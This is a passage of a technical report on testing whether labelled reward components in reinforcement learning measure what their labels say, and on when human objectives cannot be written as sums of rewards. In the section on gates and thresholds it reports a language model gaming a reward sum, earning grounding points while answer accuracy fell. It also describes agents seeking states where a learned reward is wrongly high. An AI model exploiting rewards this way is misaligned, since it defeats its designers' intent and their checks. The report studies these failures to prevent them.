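In the second row, the "treasure" value responds to the monster and the "monster" value doesn't. Both heads are correct, because the agent will reach the treasure later and will not touch the monster. A tester who expected each head to respond only to its own object would wrongly reject both.

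For value heads, the correct table therefore has to come from simulation. The tester starts the simulator in each original and each changed state, lets the agent act, and adds up the discounted rewards of each component. The agent has to follow the policy that the heads are meant to evaluate, including any exploration. Estimating the average return can take many runs. On the short route, the monster return is −1.8 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so a standard error of 0.05 requires about 240 runs per state.

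Moving the agent around an empty grid is an easier test, because both values should be 0 everywhere. If a head fails, the tester should compare its errors across actions, since an error that is the same for every action cancels out of a reward difference explanation.

The distinction also affects how to read the Monster-Treasure experiment of Lu and colleagues, who trained masks to select the coordinates each component uses. When their method had to infer the components from the total, the "treasure" mask kept some of the monster's coordinates, although the predicted rewards were accurate in the published example. When the method received the separate rewards and learned values, the "treasure" mask removed the monster's coordinates, and the researchers counted this as the optimal result. It is optimal for a treasure reward, but the value heads evaluated the agent's policy, and a monster directly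 between the agent and the treasure forces a two-step detour. A "treasure" value head without the monster's coordinates must therefore be wrong in some of those states.

Masks show which inputs can reach a head, but not how the head's output depends on them. Lu and colleagues did not test this dependence by moving the objects.

### A wrong reward that trained good agents

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, changed the state by hand when studying a learned reward with a single output. Their agent moved around an 11×11 grid and earned 1 point for reaching a goal, which appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner. They trained a network on an expert agent's moves to predict the reward from one image before each move and one after.

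The predictions were accurate, but a saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. This was strange because the agent covers the goal when it arrives, so only the first image shows where the goal was. The researchers guessed that the network gave a reward whenever the goal wasn't visible in the second image, and they built transitions to test this.

| Hand-made transition | Correct reward | Predicted reward |
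|---|---|---|
| There is no goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| There are two goals and the agent reaches one | 1 | close to 0 |
| There are many goals and the agent reaches one | 1 | negative |

The saliency map suggested which parts of the state to examine, and changing the state then showed what the network was computing. Michaud and colleagues recommend this order because changed states take more work to construct. Saliency maps alone can mislead. Lu and colleagues describe a study of the game Breakout in which a map highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, as if the agent were aiming at it, but the highlight disappeared when the researchers mirrored the bricks around the tunnel.

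In a new grid with goals in both corners, the network output about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise. Agents trained on these incorrect outputs still earned almost the same true reward as agents trained on the true reward, probably because reaching a goal scored higher than not reaching one. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a label is faithful, and a failed response test does not prove that the agent will behave badly.

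The fault could still matter in other environments. Michaud and colleagues imagine one with an object that removes every goal from the grid when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go directly to this object and get no true reward.

Another shortcut appeared in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward network relied mostly on the score display. The display changes in the same step as the reward, so the network did not need to detect what had earned the points. In Breakout, the display changes one step later, and the network relied on the ball instead. Hiding the score made the Seaquest predictions much noisier but did not change the Breakout predictions. Even so, an agent trained on the noisier Seaquest predictions scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

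A score display is a particular problem for named components because it reflects all of them. In the game Gopher, Lu and colleagues found that the saliency map for the "ground" value head centred on the scoreboard, while the map for the "ground" reward head covered more relevant areas. A response table for such a game should include a column for changing the displayed score, and every reward head should have a zero in that column.

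### Letting an algorithm choose the changes

Changes made by hand reveal only the faults that somebody thinks to test for. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, search for informative comparisons automatically. Their algorithm starts from the first state in part of an agent's path and looks for other actions that would make a useful contrast, for example by producing a very different learned reward. Every state on the new path is possible because real actions lead to it.

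One test of the method used a reward learned from demonstrations in a simulated burning building, where the agent has to rescue seven people and reduce the fire. A neural network took the place of a human reader. It received 46 hand-made features of each path, learned from 800 pairs of paths, and predicted the learned reward of new paths. The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60. It learned much less from pairs chosen at random.

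This shows that the pairs contain usable information about the reward, at least for one reward function in one environment, but not that people could extract it, since few would study 800 pairs. The paths in a pair also differ in many features, so a pair doesn't fill a single column of a response table.

The search could still help test labels if it had a different target. Wehner and colleagues found that large differences in reward were the most important property of an informative pair. To find a leak, a tester could instead search for pairs with the same true treasure reward but very different outputs from the "treasure" head.

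In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) generate new game images to explain an agent's policy. The user names an alternative action, and the system changes the image slightly so that the agent would choose that action. In a response test, the tester instead chooses the change and then observes the output.

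Their user study is the best evidence that changed states help people find a fault. It compared two agents that play Space Invaders about equally well, one of which could not see its own ship. After watching both agents play, 57% of the 30 participants picked out the faulty agent, and none correctly identified the fault. After they had studied 20 generated examples, 90% picked out the faulty agent and 60% identified the fault. The main clue was that the ship never moved in the images generated for that agent.

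Another 30 people saw real images instead. For each example, the system searched 25 million recorded frames for those in which the agent acted differently, and chose the one closest to the original in the agent's internal representation. The share of people who picked out the faulty agent fell from 63% to 47%, a change that could be due to chance, and only 17% identified the fault. The real images often differed from the original in many ways, such as extra aliens or a restarted game. In a separate study, people rated the generated images 4.00 for realism on a six-point scale, against 4.97 for real ones. Even so, the generated images, which changed less of the original, were evidently more useful.

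### Tests of labelled heads in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a response table for the labelled reward heads of a control task. The closest recent test uses answers written by language models. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained five heads to score an answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. All five heads take their input from the same frozen network.

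A language model wrote five worse versions of each of 200 good answers, with each version meant to damage one quality. Human reviewers checked and corrected the edits. The table shows each head's average response to two of the five edits, and the last column shows its response to the edit aimed at it.

| Head | Accuracy edit | Compliance edit | The head's own edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.15 | −0.33 | −0.15 |
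| Compliance | −0.11 | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| Clarity | −0.06 | −0.27 | −0.93 |
| Coverage | −0.10 | −0.39 | −0.14 |
| Fidelity | −0.09 | −0.39 | −0.17 |

Each of the five edits lowered its target head more than any other head, which is part of why Wang and colleagues describe the scores as "causally faithful". But the "accuracy", "coverage" and "fidelity" heads all fell more than twice as much when the edit damaged compliance as when it damaged the quality they name. The clarity edit also lowered "compliance" by 0.86, almost as much as it lowered "clarity".

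The compliance edits may have been harsher than the others. An answer that ignores part of a question may also in fact cover less of it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations from leakage because it has no correct table to compare with. Two larger models had scored the training answers on all five qualities. Having them score the edited answers too would provide an approximate table.

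### Changes that mislead

Some changes produce states that cannot occur, such as a grid full of goals, and a strange output on such a state is weak evidence about how a network behaves in normal play. In a simulator, the tester can set up the changed state, run it for a few steps and discard it if the physics breaks down. States that are possible but unfamiliar to the network are better kept in a separate table than discarded. A failure in that table means the label does not hold for that kind of state, though adding such states to the training data may fix this.

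Other features cannot change alone. In Ms. Pac-Man, ghosts become edible only after the player eats a power pill, and Lu and colleagues' masks for the two rewards often looked alike. A lander's leg cannot touch the ground while the craft is high in the air. The solution is to change the smallest possible group of features together and calculate the correct response to the combined change.

Suppose a lander has a tilt of 0.02 radians just before it touches down. In one version it straightens and lands on both legs, and in the other it stays tilted and lands on the left leg only. From the first version to the second, the "right leg" output should fall by 10, the "angle" output should fall by 2, and the "left leg" output should stay the same. The "left leg" head from the previous section would fail this test because it had learned to respond to the right leg's sensor.

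Generative models can change more than the tester intended. Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) point out in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* that swapping or filling in regions of a game image can easily break the rules of the game. Their more elaborate method produced a Seaquest image with two submarines, and in the later study small objects such as shots sometimes disappeared. A missing shot could change a head's output and make a working head look faulty.

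Instructing an editing model to change only one attribute does not reliably prevent other changes. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) prompts a language model to improve one attribute of an answer and change nothing else, but also to make the answer better than a rival answer, which may be impossible without changing something else. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds a check that passes or fails the edit for each attribute.

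As a control, the tester can also run an image through the generator without asking for any change and see how much the heads respond. If they respond as strongly as they did to the intended change, the test is uninformative. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses a similar control for edits to an agent's internal activations, comparing each edit with a random one of the same size. In a simulator with adjustable coordinates, the tester doesn't need generated images.

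The hardest problem is that further training can take the agent to states the test never covered. If 300 independent states drawn from the agent's current behaviour all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such states would fail. This bound no longer applies once the behaviour changes. An agent trained on the heads' outputs may also seek out the rare states where those outputs are too high, as it would with Michaud and colleagues' goal-removing object.

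The tester should therefore repeat the test as the policy changes and include states from outside the agent's own play. *When Does Reward Teach State?* reports results on the agent's own play and on random play separately, because an agent that keeps to a few situations can make its network appear to hold more information than it does. Both kinds of play may still miss states that only a more skilled agent could reach.

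### A protocol

Before training:

1. Write down what each label names, when its component should be zero, and whether its head predicts a reward or a value. For a value, state the policy.
2. List the changes to test. Include moving each object, moving the agent with no objects in reach, changing the action, and changing any display that shows the score.
3. Calculate the correct table for the reward heads, or have raters judge the changed states. Add changes until every pair of components has different correct responses somewhere.
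4. Set the largest acceptable error for each entry. Then add a known function of the agent's position to one correct component, subtract it from another, and confirm that the test detects it.
5. Set aside some of the changes and starting states for the final test.

During training:

6. At regular intervals, draw starting states from the current policy, earlier policies and random play. Record the average error, the average size of the error and the largest error for every entry.
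7. For value heads, recalculate the correct table each time by running the current policy from the original and changed states.
8. If a head fails, examine its inputs, training data and shared layers. If the changed states become training data, replace them with new ones in the test.

After training:

9. Freeze the heads and run the changes that were set aside. Then search for possible states where a head's error is largest.
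10. Publish the response table next to any explanation that uses the labels, along with the range of states it covers. Rename or remove any label that fails.
11. Repeat the test after further training, a change in the weights or a move to a new environment.

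## Human objectives that do not add up

Heads that pass every test in a response table can still train an agent to do the wrong thing, because what a person wants may not be a sum of the named components. Suppose a hospital robot has to bring a patient a pill and a glass of water to swallow it with, and neither is useful without the other. If the reward adds a "pill" component to a "water" component, the robot earns points for bringing only the water, even though both components measure what their labels say.

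A reward function can still express this objective. A single term counts as a sum, so the designer can write one component called "both delivered". The objective just can't be built by adding a "pill" component to a "water" component. Some other objectives are harder because no function of the current state and action can express them, so choosing different components doesn't help.

### A test for additivity

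In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu proved that, under mild conditions, a person's preferences among outcomes known with certainty have an additive form if at least three attributes matter and the person's trade-offs among some of them never depend on the levels of the rest. When outcomes depend on chance, the additive form requires a stricter condition called additive independence. Peter Fishburn defined it using hypothetical gambles in his 1965 paper *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, and noted that many procedures for rating people and products rely on it, often implicitly. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa covered it in their 1976 textbook on decisions with multiple objectives.

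To apply the test, ask the person to choose between two coin tosses:

- Heads, the patient gets both the pill and the water. Tails, the patient gets neither.
- Heads, the patient gets only the pill. Tails, the patient gets only the water.

Each item arrives half the time whether the choice is "both or neither" or "one or the other". The average of a sum depends only on how often each item arrives, so a person whose objective is a sum must be indifferent between the two. The patient prefers "both or neither", while someone for whom either of two painkillers would be enough prefers "one or the other".

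The test also works in reverse. Let u(x,y) be the value of having level x of one attribute and y of the other, and let x₀ and y₀ be fixed reference levels. If the person is indifferent for all levels x and y, then

```
½u(x,y) + ½u(x₀,y₀) = ½u(x,y₀) + ½u(x₀,y)

u(x,y) = u(x,y₀) + [u(x₀,y) − u(x₀,y₀)]
```

The first term on the right depends only on x and the bracket only on y, so u is a sum.

A weaker condition, utility independence, requires only that a person's preferences among gambles on one attribute stay the same whatever the fixed level of the other. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* derives more general formulas from assumptions of this kind, with the additive one as a special case. If the condition holds in both directions, the value of two attributes, each scaled from 0 to 1, is

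u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₁₂u₁u₂, with k₁ + k₂ + k₁₂ = 1.

"Both or neither" is then worth k₁₂/2 more than "one or the other", so the test measures how far the objective is from a sum. For the pill and the water, k₁₂ = 1 and the other two constants are zero.

### Balance, necessity and gambles

Suppose a self-driving car can follow three policies, which score (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4) for speed and comfort on every trip. A person who judges each trip by the worse of its two scores prefers the balanced policy. No weighted sum with non-negative weights w₁ and w₂ selects it, because its total is 4(w₁ + w₂) and at least one of the other policies always totals 5(w₁ + w₂) or more. Negative weights can select it, but only by rewarding low scores.

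"The worse score" could mean the worse of the two averages over many trips, or the worse score on each trip. The difference matters if the car may toss a coin before setting off to decide how to drive.

| Policy | Average speed, comfort | Worse of the two averages | Average of each trip's worse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Comfortable | 0, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
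| Coin toss between fast and comfortable | 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |

A fleet operator who looks only at averages should prefer the coin toss to the balanced policy, but a passenger should not, because every trip would be either slow or unpleasant. With equal weights, the coin toss and always driving fast both score 10 points, so the operator's preferred policy only ties for the highest score.

The robot with the pill and the water shows a different failure. Suppose each item earns 5 points, and the robot can either bring the water for certain or try to bring both, with a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of bringing nothing. The water earns 5 points and the attempt earns 4 on average, so the robot brings the water. Water alone doesn't help the patient, while the attempt would have delivered both items 40% of the time. Changing the weights can't fix the reward in general, because the pill alone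 and the water alone earn nothing only if both weights are zero, and then delivering both earns nothing too.

A product expresses "both are necessary" better than a sum does, and DriveZero, the driving system described earlier, multiplies its scores for this reason. Taking logarithms seems to recover a sum, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. The logarithm also keeps certain outcomes in the same order, since a larger product always has a larger logarithm. But it can reverse a choice that involves chance. Compare a certain product of 0.4 with an even chance of 0.9 or 0.1:

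| What the agent maximises | Certain 0.4 | Even chance of 0.9 or 0.1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average product | 0.40 | 0.50 | the gamble |
| Average logarithm | −0.92 | −1.20 | the certain 0.4 |

The logarithm has made the agent more cautious. A designer might want that, but should not introduce it by accident while trying to make the components add up.

### What a reward on states and actions can express

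John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person's choices among gambles amount to maximising the average of some number, called utility, if the person's preferences meet four conditions. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, must not have circular preferences, and must not change a preference when both options are mixed with the same third one (independence). Any outcome, however good or bad, must also have some probability at which it balances against the others (continuity).

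These four axioms allow the utility of an episode to depend on the whole episode in any way at all. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, ask what else an ordinary reward requires. They first add memorylessness, which means that the past never changes how a person ranks possible futures. Each step t then has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t), and if τ is everything that follows, the utility is

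u(t, then τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ).

A plain sum requires a stronger axiom, additivity. The person must be indifferent between a gamble with even chances of "t, then τ" or nothing and a gamble with even chances of t alone or τ alone. Equating the expected utilities of the two gambles gives r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), so m(t) = 1 whenever u(τ) isn't zero. This is the pill-and-water test again, applied to two stretches of time instead of two attributes. A discount factor γ can be treated as a chance of 1 − γ that the episode ends at each step. The older theorems of Debreu and Fishburn do not settle the matter because they assume that every combination of attributes is possible, but a robot, for example, cannot leave a room it hasn't entered.

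Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove a closely related result in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* and have also formalised it in the proof-checking language Lean. They point out that the four original axioms are already enough if the reward may depend on the entire history. The reward for a step is then the change in utility that the step causes. But computing this reward could require perfect memory, and the reward might have no readable components.

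Many objectives that reward functions seem unable to express need only a little of this memory. Suppose a cleaning robot passes through two rooms and should mop one and vacuum the other, in either order. Together, the two acceptable plans contain the same four pairs of room and tool as the two unacceptable ones (mopping both, vacuuming both). Their total rewards are therefore equal, so the acceptable plans cannot both earn more reward than the unacceptable ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) uses tasks of this kind to show that some objectives have no suitable reward on states and actions, and gives efficient algorithms that find a reward when one exists. Recording in the state which tool the robot used in the first room solves the problem in this example.

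Caution can also require memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward gives exactly 1 every time. If the designer subtracts a penalty proportional to the variance of the total, the second strategy is better once the penalty exceeds 2 points per unit of variance. The agent can follow that strategy only if its state records the first reward.

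Memory does not help with a limit on an average, because such a limit violates the independence axiom. Suppose a delivery robot should be as fast as possible while keeping its average battery margin at zero or above. Plan A has a speed of 1 and a margin of 0, and plan B has a speed of 5 and a margin of −2, so only A is allowed. Plan C has a speed of 0 and a margin of 4. If A and B are each mixed half and half with C, both mixtures are allowed, and the one with B is faster, at 2.5 against 0.5. Mixing has reversed the preference, so no utility function, and hence no reward, can reproduce these preferences.

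Another assumption is that a person can compare everything. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that treating every goal as reward maximisation rules out goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. Drago and colleagues let raters decline to rank two clips, but a rater who declines may not be indifferent between them. Recording the missing answer as a tie adds a preference the rater never expressed.

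### The limits for named components

For an objective that depends only on each component's average return, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if any reward on states and actions ranks all policies as the objective does, some weighted sum of the components does too. So if no choice of weights gives the right ranking, no other reward on those states and actions will. The theorem doesn't cover "both delivered", because that objective depends on whether the two deliveries happen in the same run.

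The result applies to four objectives: maximising the worst component, ranking components in strict priority, counting how many components reach a threshold, and maximising one component while keeping another within a limit. No reward function on states and actions can express any of these objectives, except in degenerate cases such as a limit that every policy satisfies.

This standard is demanding because the reward has to rank every pair of policies correctly, including bad ones. There is always a reward that makes one chosen deterministic policy optimal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh construct one by giving +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But this requires already knowing what the agent should do, and the component would measure only whether the agent did what the designer wanted. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard because training rarely finds the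 best policy in a complex task, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

Skalse and Abate's second theorem concerns risk. A person might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 points to one with an even chance of 11 or 0, although the second has the higher average. Economists often represent this preference with a curve that flattens as the total grows, such as the square root. But the first point earned is then worth 1, while the fifth is worth only √5 − √4, or about 0.24, so the reward for an action has to depend on how much the agent has already earned. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, two rewards that rank every possible sequence of states and actions in the same order must have returns that differ only by a positive factor and a constant. This rules out square roots, logarithms and the other standard curves. Some environments are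 exceptions, such as those where each state can be reached by only one path, so the state determines how much the agent has already earned.

Some instructions concern what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". A designer can penalise the states with no way back in any one environment, but no single reward works in every environment, because a change such as a locked door alters which states those are. Designers therefore need to recheck a "reversibility" component whenever the environment changes, even if its code stays the same.

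### Components with different discount rates

The additivity theorem in the first section used the same discount factor for every component. People may discount different things differently, and *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows how this leads to procrastination. In its example, an agent chooses each day between play, which has a reward of 0.5 and a daily discount factor of 0.5, and work, which has a reward of 0.3 and a daily discount factor of 0.9.

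| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent chooses to play today and work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same table and makes the same choice, so it plays forever and follows the worst plan.

The cause is a change in the relative weights of the two objectives. The value of a plan at the start is

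V = Σₜ [w₁γ₁ᵗR₁(t) + w₂γ₂ᵗR₂(t)].

Set aside the first n steps and number the remaining ones k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The rest of the plan is worth

```
Σₖ [ (w₁γ₁ⁿ) γ₁ᵏ R₁(n+k) + (w₂γ₂ⁿ) γ₂ᵏ R₂(n+k) ]
```

The brackets contain the weights that the original plan implies after n steps. Each objective's weight shrinks by its own discount factor at every step, so their ratio is

(w₂/w₁) · (γ₂/γ₁)ⁿ.

With play as objective 1 and work as objective 2, work's relative weight grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 every day, so after ten days it is about 357 times as large as at the start. An agent that keeps to its original plan therefore plays on the first day, when play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.3, and works on the second, when the weights are 0.25 and 0.27. The procrastinating agent returns to the original weights every morning.

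Pitis proves that no reward function defined on states and actions avoids this problem in general. The proof assumes that the combined objective satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that its preferences today about tomorrow match its preferences tomorrow, and that it ranks two options equally whenever every separate objective does. Under these assumptions, the combined objective must have the same discount factor as each component that influences it, which is impossible if those components have different discount factors.

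The remedy is to store one extra number per objective to track its changing weight. If the agent as a whole discounts at 0.9, the reward for play must be multiplied by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 each day, which takes it from 0.5 to 0.28 to 0.15. A chart would then show the "play" component falling daily, although playing is as much fun as before. The component's value also depends on when the clock started, and Pitis warns that if the agent always follows the first day's plan, that day's preferences determine its whole future. Restarting the clock every N days makes the agent play once every N days. Pitis's compromise is to phase out old weights gradually. The mathematics doesn't determine how much the past should count, which is a question about values.

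### Interaction terms

If the reward leaves out a combination of outcomes, the simplest fix is to add a component for it. The hospital robot's reward becomes a weighted sum of "pill", "water" and "both delivered", and the component values still add up. But the new component has to combine deliveries across the whole task. If the robot delivers the pill at step 10 and the water at step 30, multiplying the two rewards at each step always gives zero, so the state has to record the earlier delivery.

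An interaction belongs to a pair of labels, so any attempt to divide it between them is arbitrary. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose contributions overlap, such as drones that count objects on the ground. Suppose drone A sees three objects and drone B sees two, and one of these is the same object. The team sees four objects, not five. The method adds the drones one at a time and credits each with the objects it adds:

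| Order | Credit for A | Credit for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B first | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The credits always sum to the total, but B's credit doubles if B comes first, so a reader who saw only one row might conclude that B was a poor drone. Showing 3 for A, 2 for B and −1 for the overlap avoids this. Ordering the drones is convenient for computation, and the researchers prove that choosing their policies one after another achieves at least half the best possible return when the environment's rules are known.

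### Gates and thresholds

A gate multiplies one component by a measure of success on another, so good style earns nothing when the main task fails. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives a practitioner's account of why this can be necessary. Its evidence comes from a language model that answered questions using a search tool, not from a control task, but the reward was also a sum of components. The model earned points for a correct answer and for grounding its answer in the retrieved text, and lost points for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

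The five terms were independent, so the model could earn points for grounding even if its answer was wrong. At step 500, it answered 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, this had fallen to 19.9%, although the training reward was about 0.50 and the grounding score about 88%. Training later collapsed. Verma suspected that the model was reaching the maximum answer length and doubled the limit, but training collapsed again.

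Verma then put the four secondary terms behind a gate. If f is the correctness score, between 0 and 1, and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model, the new reward is

R = f + f·σ(f) × (grounding − penalties).

The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at f = 0.5 and 0.73 for a fully correct one. Grounding now adds to the reward only to the extent that the answer is right. But the same gate also switches off the penalties, so a completely wrong answer loses no points however many searches the model wastes. If the penalties outweigh grounding by more than about 1.37 points, a correct answer scores below a wrong one. Keeping the weighted penalties small, or leaving them outside the gate, would be safer.

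Verma reports that the gate stopped the exploitation, but warns that it can also stop learning on very hard tasks, where almost every answer is wrong and the gate stays shut. In a later comparison, a run without the gate did worse but didn't collapse, so independent terms don't always lead to collapse. Some early evaluations in the project used only about 36 questions per data set, so small differences between runs are unreliable.

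Gating a component changes what its label means. The "grounding" component now rewards grounding only when the answer is correct, so making the answer wrong should lower it. A tester who had not updated the correct entries in the response table would mistake this drop for leakage. The label should therefore change, perhaps to "grounding when correct".

Thresholds have a similar effect. A component that gives 1 point for staying below a noise limit and 0 otherwise gives the agent no reason to be any quieter once it is below the limit. If the limit applies to a whole run, the state also needs to include a running total of the noise.

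### Priority orderings

People sometimes rank objectives instead of weighing them, for example by considering speed only when two robots are equally safe. If safety and speed can take any value on a continuous scale, no way of giving each robot a single score can reproduce this ranking. Each level of safety would need its own interval of scores to hold all the speeds, and these intervals could not overlap. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, but there are more levels of safety than fractions, so the intervals cannot all exist.

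Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, learn a more forgiving ordering from people's comparisons. A difference counts only if it is larger than a threshold ε. With d_i as A's lead over B on reward i and α_i as the rater's consistency, the model for two rewards is

```
P_i(better)  = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_i(d_i − ε_i)))
P_i(worse)   = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_i(−d_i − ε_i)))
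P_i(similar) = 1 − P_i(better) − P_i(worse)

P(A over B)  = P_1(better) + P_1(similar) · P_2(better)
```

Suppose safety comes before speed, with α = 3 and ε = 1 for both. If A and B are equally safe and A is 3 points faster, people choose A 95% of the time. If A is also 2 points less safe, they choose it only 5% of the time, even if it is 30 points faster. In a weighted sum, a large enough lead in speed would always make up for the loss in safety.

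The method learns the reward functions, their order and the thresholds together. Hüyük and colleagues demonstrate it on examples inspired by organ transplants and by cancer treatment, where doctors balance effectiveness against side effects. The learned functions have no names, so a person still has to work out that the top one means "safety". A bar chart would mislead unless it showed the order, because speed has no influence when the robots differ clearly in safety, however large its bar is.

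Thresholds can create circular preferences. Suppose robots A, B and C score 0, 0.8 and 1.6 for safety and 6, 4 and 2 for speed, and both thresholds are 1. A beats B because they are similarly safe and A is faster, and B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A because their safety scores differ by 1.6, which exceeds the threshold. No robot is best, so an agent can't simply maximise these preferences. Hüyük and colleagues allow people's comparisons to contain such circles, and their model describes the comparisons without correcting them.

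### Constraints and non-linear totals

A constraint keeps each component separate. For example, an agent can maximise speed subject to a limit on the average number of crashes. One common training method raises the weight on crashes while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. The component labels keep their meaning, but the weight depends on how hard the limit is to meet. If the agent meets the limit easily, the weight can fall to zero even though crashes still matter. As with normalised advantages, the weights used in training do not represent the designer's priorities.

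Skalse and Abate suggest a more general method for any smooth function U of the components' average returns J₁, …, J_k, including a softened version of "maximise the worst". A small change in the policy changes U by

ΔU ≈ Σ_i (∂U/∂J_i) · ΔJ_i.

At each moment, the agent improves an ordinary weighted sum whose weights depend on its current performance. If U = J₁J₂ and the agent scores J₁ = 8 for speed and J₂ = 2 for comfort, the weight on speed is 2 and the weight on comfort is 8. The component values remain meaningful under the agent's policy. A bar chart that uses the current weights can still explain a small change in policy, but it would be wrong after a large one.

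Here again, averages differ from single runs. The method can maximise the worse of two averages, which in the car example means tossing a coin between a fast trip and a comfortable one. To protect each passenger, the designer has to apply U to each trip's scores and average the results. The agent then also needs the running scores in its state, and the reward at the end of the trip no longer splits cleanly into speed and comfort.

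### The case for sums

Weighted sums have a theoretical justification as well as a practical one. In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the preferences of the group and of each member satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Pitis applies this result to an agent's objectives and concludes that linear sums are justified when the objectives share a discount rate. A designer who rejects a sum has to reject one of these assumptions. In the pill and water example, the indifference assumption fails, because the two coin tosses give "pill" and "water" the same averages but are not equally good for the patient.

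Sums are also less restrictive than they look. Each component can be any function of the state, and the state can include whatever memory the task needs. Suppose the objectives are defined by averages and the agent may choose at random among its policies at the start of each run. Then every policy that no other policy beats on all components at once is best or tied for best under some non-negative weights. When policies tie, however, the agent has no reason to choose the compromise that the designer wanted.

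A sum can also be a good approximation to an objective that is not additive, a use that *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* discusses for its simplified formulas. Near the point where two scores x and y are both 0.9, their product is roughly

xy ≈ 0.9x + 0.9y − 0.81,

with an error of exactly (x − 0.9)(y − 0.9). If both scores fall by 0.1, the sum is wrong by only 0.01. If both fall to 0.1, it is wrong by 0.64, and it gives −0.63 where the product is 0.01. The approximation is therefore best for a skilled agent that already does well on both components, and worst early in training, when the agent may be able to do one thing well and not the other. A designer who plans to use a sum should put the coin-toss question to people at the low scores of an untrained agent as well as the high scores of a finished one.
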